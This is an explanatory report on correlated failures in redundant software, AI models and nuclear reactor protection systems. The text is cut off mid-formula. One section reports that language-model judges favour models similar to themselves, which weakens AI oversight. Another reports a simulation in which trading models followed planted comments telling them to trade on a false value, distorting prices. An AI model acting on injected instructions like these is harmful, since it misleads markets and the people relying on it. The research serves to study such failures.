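Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The students were not allowed to discuss the work among themselves. The program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the output with that of a reference program. The original version of the reference program had already run on several million cases.

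The programs were individually reliable, with six never failing and an average failure rate of 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 127 such cases. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be chance. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

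Programs written at different universities also failed on the same cases. One Irvine program failed only 97 times, and one Virginia program failed on 94 of those cases.

The published counts also show how much a second or third program helped. The table gives averages over every possible pair and trio of the 27 programs.

| | Failures per million cases | Predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | |
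| Both programs in a pair | 13 | 0.4 |
| At least two programs in a trio | 37 | 1.1 |

Where either program in a pair was enough to keep a system safe, adding the second removed about 98% of the failures, but multiplying the two failure rates would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of about 36. The results also varied a lot around these averages. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

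Many of the shared faults came from misunderstanding the mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do if the angle is 180 degrees. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

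Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. The second possibility should worry certifiers, because the people who design the tests may share the programmers' misconceptions. In a later study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to detect the faults that made programs fail together.

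### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. They argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. They also considered the student participants' programming casual, the 200 acceptance tests too few and the problem too small. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 in a UCLA study. The UCLA teams had removed 82 faults before their programs were accepted, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

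In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They said UCLA's specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and variables, which limited how much the programs could differ. They added that counting identical faults can miss shared failures, because two programs can fail on the same input through different mistakes. The UCLA study had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict.

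A NASA-led project provided the best check on who was right. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs, using a process close to UCLA's, and John Kelly, one of the critics, helped analyse them. The group's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also reported that the programs did not fail independently. Voting still reduced failures, from 0.6% of cases for the average program to 0.02% for the average trio.

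One of the critics' objections is stronger than Knight and Leveson acknowledged. Knight and Leveson counted a trio as failing whenever two of its programs failed, even if the two gave different wrong answers. That is reasonable for a missile defence system, which has to act at once. But a laboratory that gets different readings from two tools can stop and ask a person, as the Swedish signals could turn red. For that laboratory, the dangerous cases are those where both tools give the same wrong reading.

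The experiment also covered only one problem, which students solved in a few hundred lines of code. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs. The experiment refuted the general assumption that independently built programs fail independently, but it did not show how strongly other programs' failures would be linked.

### Why separate work does not make failures independent

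Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a task, and let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that one picked at random fails on input $x$. This measures how hard the input is. If two teams work separately, both of their programs fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all the inputs that users meet gives

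$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second is the variance of $\theta$, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any realistic task some inputs are harder than others, so on average two separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

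Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, with $\theta = 0.2$, and the rest have $\theta = 0$. A typical program then fails on 0.2% of inputs. Two programs both fail on 4% of the hard inputs, or 4 in 10,000 of all inputs, which is a hundred times the 4 in a million expected if they failed independently. When the first program fails, the input must be hard, so the chance that the second also fails is 20% instead of 0.2%.

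No developer in this example copied another's work, so a certifier could keep two developers completely apart and still see this result. In Knight and Leveson's data, the variance accounts for more than 95% of the average pair's joint failures.

Voting can help even less. In the same example, a majority vote of three programs fails on 0.1% of inputs, which only halves the failure rate of a single program. If $\theta$ were 0.6 on the hard inputs, voting would increase the failure rate, because most programs would get those inputs wrong. A single program would fail on 0.6% of all inputs, a trio on 0.65%, and a very large panel on almost 1%. Eckhardt and Lee think such cases are unlikely in practice. In an example they consider more realistic, voting helps, but it takes 17 programs to get below one failure in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently.

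A certifier can detect strong dependence with relatively few tests by running two components on the same inputs. In 10,000 test cases, the two programs in the first example have a 98% chance of failing together at least once, compared with 4% if they were independent. Showing that dependence is negligible is much harder. To be 99% confident that the joint failure rate is no higher than 4 in a million, the certifier would need about 1.15 million cases without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for the most critical software.

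### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats both programs as products of the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own pattern of hard inputs, and the formula becomes

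$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the next table, each method again has $\theta = 0.2$ on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest.

| Share of method A's hard inputs that are also hard for method B | Joint failures per million inputs |
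|---|---|
| 100% | 400 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 10% | 40 |
| 1% (the overlap expected by chance) | 4 |
| 0% | 0 |

Programs built by different methods can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, at least in theory. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently justify relying on this in a real project. When Littlewood and Miller analysed Knight and Leveson's data, they found a positive correlation. They found a negative correlation in another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived.

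A different method is also a poor choice if it is much less reliable. If method B shares only half of A's hard inputs but fails on those 60% of the time, a program by A and a program by B fail together on 600 inputs per million, compared with 400 for two programs by A. A certifier that approves a weak product for the sake of variety could leave its users worse off.

Separate development cannot protect against a mistake in the shared requirements either. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Certified tools have a similar weakness if their determinations prescribe the same workflow. For example, two programs that read liver biopsies can both go wrong if the scanner they share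 distorts the image.

### The same wrong answers from different language models

Cheap AI-written code has renewed interest in N-version programming, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Writing five versions of a program used to cost about five times as much as writing one, but a language model can now produce extra versions cheaply. Those versions may still fail on the same inputs. A certifier choosing between language models from different companies faces the same uncertainty, because the models may have learned from much of the same text.

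Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, using two leaderboards and a task in which models screened résumés. Accurate models often agree simply because they are both right, so for the leaderboards the researchers measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time. Models picking wrong answers at random would agree 33% of the time on questions with four options and 11% of the time on questions with ten, the usual formats on the two leaderboards.

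Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. A certifier that approves only the most accurate models may therefore be approving those whose remaining errors are most alike.

Weaker models aren't a better choice just because they share a smaller fraction of their errors, since stronger models can still fail together less often. Suppose two weak models each get 20% of questions wrong and share half of their errors, so both are wrong on 10% of questions. Two strong models might each get 5% wrong and share 80% of their errors, so both are wrong on only 4%. The second strong model is a poorer check on the first, but the first makes fewer mistakes.

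Models can seem to share a mistake when the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. On one of the 160, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others, 36 did. At least some of this agreement came from flaws in the test.

Language models also seem to make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If the three were equally accurate, averaging their forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent.

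Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research, but the comparison may exaggerate the difference. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and every forecaster is scored against the same outcome. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have an error correlation of 1 without sharing any mistaken belief.

### AI models that grade other models

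Correlated errors matter most when one model checks another. Developers often use a language model as a judge of other models' answers, and a certifier might do the same when examining a product. Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), developed a measure of similarity that works like the kappa used to test AIM-NASH:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

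The expected agreement depends on the models' accuracy. In the simplest version of the measure, which considers only whether each answer is right, two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%, of questions if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, and Kim and colleagues suggest it may be preferable to their own measure when those probabilities are available.

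Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. Suppose a model and its judge each get 20 of 100 four-option questions wrong, including 12 of the same questions, and choose the same wrong answer on seven of those 12. If the judge marks by comparing the model's answers with its own, it approves seven of the model's 20 mistakes. An equally accurate judge with independent errors would approve about one. A certifier that used a model similar to the product as its examiner could therefore approve the product partly because both make the same mistakes.

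### Traders with the same false information

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios to study what happens when similar models act in the same market. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how strongly the remaining behaviour was correlated between each pair of models. Pairs that scored higher on general tests of ability were more strongly correlated, while having the same developer made no significant difference. The evidence is thinner than 21 separate pairs would provide, because all 21 pairs came from the same seven models.

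Correlation limits what more models can contribute. If $N$ models each have residual variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\sigma^2.$$

Adding models shrinks only the first term. In the trading data, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and the second term was 0.010. Five models would reduce the variance to about 0.012, but no number of similar models could reduce it below 0.010. A higher correlation does not always mean more risk, because better models may have a lower $\sigma^2$.

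Ross and colleagues then simulated markets in which traders run by one language model competed with traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information about the asset's value, prices stayed closer to that value as the share of AI traders rose. This effect reversed when every AI trader saw comments saying the stated value was 25% to 30% too high, along with instructions to trade on a lower figure. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. Traders run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

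The simulations do not show whether a mixture of models would have been safer, because each market used only one model. The shared false information and the instruction to act on it may explain more of the damage than any similarity in how the models were built. In a certified workflow, two different models that consult the same database can likewise repeat the same false entry.

### How much agreement counts as too much

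Any claim that models are too similar needs a baseline for how often independent models would agree. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that the choice of baseline can determine the conclusion. Garg and Raghavan have also contributed to the research on this topic, Garg through the study by Kim and colleagues and Raghavan through the two-firm hiring model.

Many earlier measures use a baseline that accounts for each model's accuracy but treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions, which each of two models answers correctly 95% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each answers correctly 40% of the time. Each model gets 84% right overall, so the accuracy baseline predicts that both will be wrong on about 2.6 questions. But even if their errors are independent on every question, both will be wrong on about 7.4, because both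 often miss the hard ones. An analyst using the accuracy baseline will report nearly three times as many joint errors as expected, while one who allows for difficulty will report no excess.

Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty with a standard model from educational testing. The probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$\Phi(a_i s_j + d_i),$$

where $s_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the question is, $a_i$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. They applied this to each possible answer separately, so it can also allow for wrong answers that are especially tempting. On data from 72 models and another 451, much of the apparent excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

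This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found little excess correlation. When they added models from other developers, they found more among the OpenAI models, because the added models could answer some questions that had seemed hard. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

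Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models in the smaller collection were really independent, but they concluded that the larger one, in which most models had publicly available weights, contained some real monoculture. Its models formed two clusters that seemed to match who had built the models and how, and did not match differences in subject knowledge.

A relying party that only wants to know how well a second model would check the first can largely ignore this dispute. In the example with easy and hard questions, both models are wrong on 7.4 questions whichever baseline the analyst uses. Eckhardt and Lee's $\theta(x)$ measures difficulty, and they argued that difficulty alone can make separately built programs fail together.

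The baseline matters more when deciding how to respond to the joint errors. If every model fails because the case is hard, switching suppliers will not help much, and a person or a laboratory test may be a better check. If the models fail because they learned from the same flawed data, a model with different training could help.

### Using the differences that remain

Language models still differ enough that comparing them is useful. In the study by Kim and colleagues, even on the leaderboard with 60% agreement, two models that were both wrong gave different answers 40% of the time. Across the 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong, the share of models that chose the most common wrong answer ranged from about 23% to 100%.

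In the example, the model and its judge would disagree on 13 of the model's 20 mistakes. The judge gets eight of those questions right, and on about five both are wrong in different ways. They would also disagree on eight questions that the model got right and the judge got wrong. A person who checked all 21 disagreements would find about two-thirds of the model's mistakes but miss the other seven, because both models gave the same wrong answer.

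Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, examined whether developers can create such differences on purpose with only one dataset. They found that this depends on why a model gets a case wrong. When the cause is a random choice made during training, training again on the same data can produce a model that gets the case right. They proved that the chance that every model fails on the same case then falls exponentially with the number of models, provided the learning method has a certain kind of stability.

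Retraining doesn't help if the data lack the necessary examples. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group with an unusual form of a disease. A random dataset of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on it may make the same mistake about them. With 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%.

Developers can also divide a large dataset and train each model on a separate part. Suppose a model trained on one part has a 10% chance of getting a particular case wrong. If three models learn from independent parts of that size, the chance that all three get it wrong is 0.1%. This requires three times as much data as training one model. Without the extra data, each model has less to learn from and is likely to be less accurate.

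Dividing the data only helps if the full dataset covers the cases that matter. Two liver-toxicity models trained on different halves of a list of older drugs could still both make wrong predictions about a new kind of chemical unlike anything on the list.

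## How the US nuclear regulator reuses approvals and guards against common failure

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when instruments detect a dangerous condition, such as excessive pressure. The system usually has several channels, each with its own sensors and electronics, so one broken channel cannot prevent a shutdown. But if every channel runs the same program, one mistake in it can disable them all.

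The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, lets many plants rely on a single approval of a digital control platform. It also requires each plant to examine what would happen if the same fault affected every channel, and in many cases the plant must have a backup of a different design.

### One approval for many plants

A digital control platform is a set of electronic modules, basic software and design tools that engineers use to build the control systems for a particular plant. The manufacturer describes the platform in a topical report, and the NRC publishes its findings in a safety evaluation. As Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) explains, operating plants can then use the platform to replace old safety systems, and new reactors can use it from the start. An operator cites the topical report when it asks the NRC to amend the plant's licence.

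The more closely the operator follows the topical report, the more work it saves. In 2011 the NRC set out three levels of review. An operator that uses an approved platform unchanged gets the lightest review, one that departs from the topical report gets a moderate one, and one that chooses an unapproved platform gets the most extensive. This scheme is less strict than the FAA's version lock.

According to NRC guidance, even the lightest review requires the operator to answer the questions that the safety evaluation left for each application, and to account for any rules or guidance that have changed since. The operator also has to show that the equipment can do its particular job in the plant. It does not have to resend documents that the NRC has already approved.

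One such platform is the Highly Integrated Protection System (HIPS), which began development in 2010 with the reactor designer NuScale. The NRC received the topical report in 2015 and approved the platform for safety systems in 2017. According to Mirion (2026), the company that now owns HIPS, the approval covers a family of modules built around chips with circuits that engineers can configure for a particular task. It does not cover what those circuits should do in a given reactor, so the operator still has to show, for example, that its system reads the right sensors, acts at the right pressure and responds quickly enough.

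An approved platform, like a biomarker qualified by the FDA, is of little use until somebody decides to rely on it. The first HIPS system for an operating US plant shipped to Oconee in South Carolina in 2026, nine years after the regulator approved the platform.

The NRC can also review an addition to an approved platform without reviewing the whole platform again. The maker of another platform, RadICS, submitted a supplement on 17 April 2020 and received the final evaluation by 23 June. The public version of RPC Radics' *RadICS Topical Report* includes the NRC's original and revised evaluations, so later users can see what the agency examined. The EMA has no comparable procedure for AIM-NASH.

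Many plants can use the same successful platform. The French company Framatome told Nuclear Engineering International that 45 plants in 17 countries had 90 safety systems from its TELEPERM XS family. A fault in such a platform could exist in dozens of plants at once. The NRC requires each US plant to plan separately for common failure, so a fault that the platform review missed should not cause an accident at any of them. Regulators could still have to close many plants at the same time while engineers repaired the fault.

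### The policy of 1993

US regulators worried about common failures before reactors had digital protection systems. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, asked manufacturers to check their designs for such failures. Its 1971 design criteria told designers to consider whether redundant parts might fail together.

Software made the problem worse. Analog systems typically used a separate circuit for each function, whereas digital systems often run many functions on shared computers. In 1993 the commissioners who head the NRC adopted a policy with four points:

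1. The applicant must assess whether the plant has enough defence in depth and diversity. Defence in depth means several layers of protection, all of which would have to fail before the public came to harm. Diversity means that the layers work differently.
2. The applicant must analyse a common failure during each event in the plant's accident analysis. It may use realistic assumptions instead of worst-case ones.
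3. If a common failure could disable a safety function, the plant must have a different means of performing that function or another one that protects the reactor. This fallback may be ordinary equipment if it is reliable enough.
4. The control room must have independent displays and controls, so that operators can start the most important safety functions by hand.

The commissioners allowed realistic assumptions because they considered common failures too unlikely to count among the accidents that a plant's design must fully withstand. But under the third point, an applicant could not avoid the fallback by arguing that a common failure would add little to the plant's overall risk.

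### What changed in 2023

The industry wanted more flexibility, and in April 2022 its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, sent the NRC a white paper with a covering letter titled *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* (Campbell, 2022). That August, the NRC's senior staff official asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk-based arguments, in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022). The commissioners agreed, with changes, in May 2023, and the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) now explains to reviewers how to apply the policy.

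| | 1993 policy | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of a common failure | Realistic assumptions | Realistic assumptions, a risk-based approach, or both |
| When the plant must have a fallback | Whenever a common failure could disable a safety function | When the failure matters to overall risk and the applicant has not shown that other measures are adequate |
| Independent manual controls | Required | Required, unless a different approach gives a comparable level of safety |

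The decision in the last row went further than the staff had proposed. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to apply risk arguments to the manual controls too. Dorman objected that without independent controls, operators could not start critical functions by hand if the digital system failed. The commissioners kept the requirement but allowed applicants to propose an alternative.

Applicants still cannot get approval for a high-importance system by claiming that good design makes a common-cause software failure unlikely. The staff said they had too little experience to trust such estimates. Applicants can instead assume a deliberately pessimistic probability of failure and calculate how much it would add to the risk of reactor core damage.

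Suppose a plant needs its digital protection system once every ten years. The applicant assumes that all channels fail on 1 in 1,000 of those occasions, and that the plant's other equipment then fails to protect the core 1 time in 100. The added risk is

$$0.1 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$$

or one in a million per year. The NRC would consider whether this was small enough and whether the plant kept adequate safety margins. Most of the protection in this example comes from the other equipment and from how seldom the plant needs the system, so the new policy helps most where a plant already has some other defence.

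### How an applicant can satisfy the NRC

The NRC asks for more analysis where a failure would do more harm. A system that shuts down the reactor always needs a detailed assessment. An air-conditioning chiller for the control room needs a less rigorous one, because staff have other ways to control the temperature and could shut down the plant if necessary.

An applicant can remove a common failure from further consideration by building the system from two different parts, each able to do the whole job. The parts must not share anything whose failure could disable both, such as a power supply or maintenance tools. The NRC may also accept other methods, such as a timer that moves equipment to a safe position if the software stops responding. Once it approves a method, later applicants can reuse it under the same conditions.

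Thorough testing is another option, but only for very simple devices, because the tests have to cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. CrowdStrike's tests would have fallen far short of this standard. A device with 20 on-off inputs has about a million combinations. A machine running 1,000 tests a second could test them all in under 20 minutes, but it would need about 35 years to test every sequence of just two combinations.

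If the applicant cannot rule out a common failure, it can show that the plant would still keep any release of radiation within set limits. Otherwise it can rely on a dissimilar fallback, which may be an existing system, a new one or the plant's operators. Many plants have separate equipment to shut down the reactor if the normal shutdown fails, and this can serve as the fallback if the same fault would not disable it.

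Operators count as a backup only if they have enough time to act, displays that the fault has not affected, and controls whose signals do not pass through the failed equipment. The pathologist who checks AIM-NASH is less independent, because the tool's score is already on the screen.

A common fault can also start equipment when it isn't needed. The NRC warns that if an emergency cooling system starts only partly but the displays show a full start, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if nothing had started.

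### The beta-factor model

Engineers often estimate the risk of common failure with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed fraction β of a component's failures comes from causes that disable every similar component at the same time, and that the remaining failures are independent.

If each of two channels fails with probability $Q$, the probability that both fail is

$$P = \beta Q + [(1-\beta)Q]^2.$$

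With $Q$ at 1 in 1,000 and β at 5%, the first term is 50 in a million and the second about 0.9 in a million, so both channels fail about 51 times in a million. If the channels were independent, both would fail once in a million. A shared fraction of 5% therefore makes joint failure about fifty times more likely.

Adding a third identical channel barely helps. If any one of the three is enough to shut down the reactor, the chance that the digital system fails drops from 50.9 to 50.0 in a million, because the shared causes disable the third channel too. If the plant instead adds a dissimilar fallback that fails 1 time in 10, independently of the digital system, the two would fail together only about 5 times in a million. A less reliable but independent fallback can therefore reduce the risk far more than another identical channel, which is a good reason for the NRC to accept ordinary equipment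 in this role.

### Where β comes from

The results depend heavily on β, and published values vary widely. The next table gives the chance that both channels fail at several β values from the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, which Idaho National Laboratory prepared and the agency published in June 2026. Each channel again fails 1 time in 1,000.

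| β | Origin of the value | Both channels fail, per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Lowest value assumed in a 1998 study for the NRC | 11 |
| 0.03 | Norwegian offshore handbook, hardwired safety systems | 31 |
| 0.05 | Same handbook, programmable safety systems | 51 |
| 0.07 | Same handbook, standard industrial controllers | 71 |
| 0.2 | Highest value assumed in the 1998 study | 201 |
| 1 | Common assumption for identical software | 1,000 |

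The handbook's values rest partly on expert judgement. The 1998 study assumed its values because it had no suitable data from nuclear plants. An international safety standard, IEC 61508, offers a more systematic method, in which engineers score precautions, such as keeping channels physically apart, and convert the score into a value for β. But this method also relies on judgement, and it does not explicitly cover software.

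The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, has proposed 0.05 for digital components in general. It based this figure on pooled data and intends it for plants that have already followed its method for dealing with design errors, so other plants would have no basis for using it.

Software fits the model poorly. Hardware wears out, and wear in one channel may have little to do with wear in the others. A software mistake is in every copy, so channels that receive the same inputs should fail together, which is why analysts often set β to 1. The true value can be lower if the trigger does not reach every copy, as with the solar radiation suspected in the A320 incident.

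Operating records leave the value of β uncertain. The Electric Power Research Institute examined 49 digital failures in US nuclear safety systems between 1987 and 2006. In 27 of them, redundant channels shared a defect, but no shared defect disabled a whole safety system. The estimate of β is therefore 55% if it counts shared defects and zero if it counts only system failures. Even if all 49 cases had been fair tests of whether a failure would spread, a β of about 6% would still be compatible with none spreading.

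Later records have other gaps. An industry database contains 636 possible digital failures from 1997 to 2023, but gives no known cause for 88% of those involving hardware or 61% of those involving software. It also doesn't record how often plants called on each piece of software or how long it ran, so analysts cannot calculate a reliable failure rate from it.

In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) tried to compensate for the shortage of data by estimating β from features of the software. In a related case study, Bao's team estimated β at about 0.17 and 0.21 for processors in a shutdown system. The NRC report comments favorably on the structured approach but notes that the case study used assumed data, which limits its use in licensing.

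A dissimilar fallback makes it less important to know β. In the two-channel example, the fallback that fails 1 time in 10 reduces the risk tenfold whether β is 0.05 or 1. This works only if the fallback fails independently of the main system. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can fail together, so a second computer is not necessarily a good fallback. The NRC requires a documented reason to think the fallback is unlikely to share the main system's fault.

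### Cost, delay and the first adopter

An industry speaker told the NRC commissioners in October 2018 that the approval processes were "just too cumbersome". The speaker had been through the decade it took to approve and install one digital protection system at Oconee, and complained that the agency wanted absolute certainty instead of reasonable assurance.

This complaint is about safety as well as money, because if digital equipment is more reliable, a slow review keeps plants dependent on older equipment for longer. The speaker had an interest in easier approval, but Dorman also accepted that digital systems increase reliability and bring safety benefits. Still, digital failures caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor shutdowns in the United States between 2016 and 2023, according to the NRC's 2026 study. Judging whether digital equipment did better or worse than analog equipment would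 also require knowing how much digital equipment the plants had.

The NRC responded mainly by shortening the review for operators that reuse an approved platform. Under a revised procedure, it asks for fewer documents and can approve the design before the manufacturer tests the finished system at the factory. The operator then learns earlier whether it can go ahead, but the NRC has to decide without those test results.

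The 2023 policy addressed another part of the complaint by making the fallback less automatic, but the guidance was still not simple. Commenters on the latest version objected that its terms were inconsistent and its way of ranking systems by importance was confusing. The NRC staff agreed about the terms but refused to limit the guidance to equipment that the rules class as safety-related.

Operators still hesitated to be the first to use the faster procedure for a critical protection system. *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, attributes this to the regulatory and financial risks that companies saw in going first. The first operator pays to find out what the NRC will accept, and its competitors can learn from the result. Drug companies have a similar reason to wait for another company to validate a biomarker. The US Department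 of Energy supported the first nuclear adopter, Constellation, which wanted to upgrade its Limerick plant in Pennsylvania.

In January 2026, Limerick became the first operating plant with NRC permission to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one. Constellation (2026) put the cost at $167 million, or about $84 million for each of the plant's two reactors. That figure covers the whole upgrade, so it does not show how much the review or the precautions against common failure added.

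Other operators can study the decision, but not all the evidence behind it. The NRC issued two versions of its safety evaluation, one containing proprietary information and a public one without it. The NRC also added a licence condition, proposed by Constellation, about analysing the tests that qualify the new equipment for use in the plant. An operator that copied Limerick's design would still have to assess common failure in its own plant, where the older fallback equipment might differ.

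## When to share a certified component and how to limit the dependence

The NRC lets many plants share an approved platform but requires each plant to plan for a fault that affects every channel. Most of the other cases involved a shared component but no such plan.

| Case | What the examiner approved | Who could rely on it | Treatment of changes | How the weakness came to light | Time to repair | Fallback |
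|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM-NASH | AI reader and its workflow | Any sponsor of a MASH trial | Locked version, no EMA procedure for approving a new one | EMA review of the company's test data | No repair reported | Scoring by hand |
| Microsoft email under FedRAMP | Security of a cloud service | Every federal agency | Monitoring and notice of significant changes | One customer's own alert | About 9 days | Not needed, as email kept working |
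| Infineon's library | Chips and cryptographic code | Card makers and their customers | New evaluation | Outside researchers | 9 months until Estonia suspended its cards; many other devices can't be updated | Mobile-ID in Estonia |
| CrowdStrike | Windows driver without its later content files | Any customer | New certificate for drivers, none for content files | Crashing computers | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, 10 days to restore 99% of sensors | Some Macs and Linux machines, by luck |
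| Airbus A320 | Flight-control software | Airlines | Records of each version by part number | One incident in flight | 29 days to act, 3 more for nearly all aircraft | Earlier version and a second type of computer |
| pymetrics | Method of building models, in a private audit | 156 employers | Company rechecks | Outside researchers using company records | Unknown | Very little, as recruiters couldn't read every application |
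| 27 student programs | Each program, after 200 tests | Nobody (an experiment) | None | A million further tests | Not applicable | A second program, which removed 98% of failures |
| Nuclear platforms | Control modules and basic software | Any US reactor operator | Separate review of additions | No loss of a whole safety system in 49 recorded failures | Not applicable | Often compulsory |

AIM-NASH is the only case in which the certifier noticed the main weakness, and it approved the tool anyway. In the other cases where real users were affected, a customer, an outside researcher or the failure itself revealed the weakness after approval.

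Several of the faults lay just outside what was examined. Microsoft's old key belonged to its consumer system, CrowdStrike's trigger arrived after certification, and the pymetrics audit used a reference group instead of real applicants. Infineon's signing leak, however, was in code that about 80 evaluations had covered.

Repairs went fastest where an acceptable earlier version existed and someone knew which users had the faulty one. Airlines had both.

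The table cannot show how often sharing goes wrong. Failures attract investigators, while thousands of uneventful certificates attract nobody.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Aircraft and reactors have specifications, so an examiner can list the hazards and check each one. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that AI lacks much of this. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it. Many tasks have no agreed right answer, so examiners often settle for showing that the model is no worse than whatever it replaces. The result then depends on what the model is compared with. AIM-NASH, for example, looked better against individual pathologists than against the panels it would replace. The supplier may also change the model without the user's consent, so users can't assume that a certified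 configuration stays fixed.

Separately certified AI systems can also fail in combination. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that agents built on similar models may share a weakness, which they call "monoculture collapse", and that agents may reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them. A Common Criteria laboratory at least checks that a card's software uses the chip as the chipmaker intended, but certificates for two AI agents would provide little evidence about what happens when one acts on the other's output.

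AI also differs from nuclear power in scale. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, the NRC. A general-purpose AI model may be part of millions of business processes, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the think tank CSIS. No regulator could examine each of those processes as the NRC examines a plant.

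Hosted AI is easier to fix than chips or aircraft because the provider controls every copy. It can restore an earlier version for all users within about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but it must first notice that something is wrong, which is the hard part.

### When harm grows faster than the number of failures

In the forty-firm example, one certified tool cut the expected number of failures but made them all happen together. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harm grows with the number of firms that fail in the same year. If it grows with the square of that number, ten failures do 100 times the harm of one.

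Let $m$ certified tools each serve an equal share of the forty firms. Each tool fails with probability $p$ in a year, and any two fail together with probability $r$. If $N$ is the number of firms that fail, the expected harm index is

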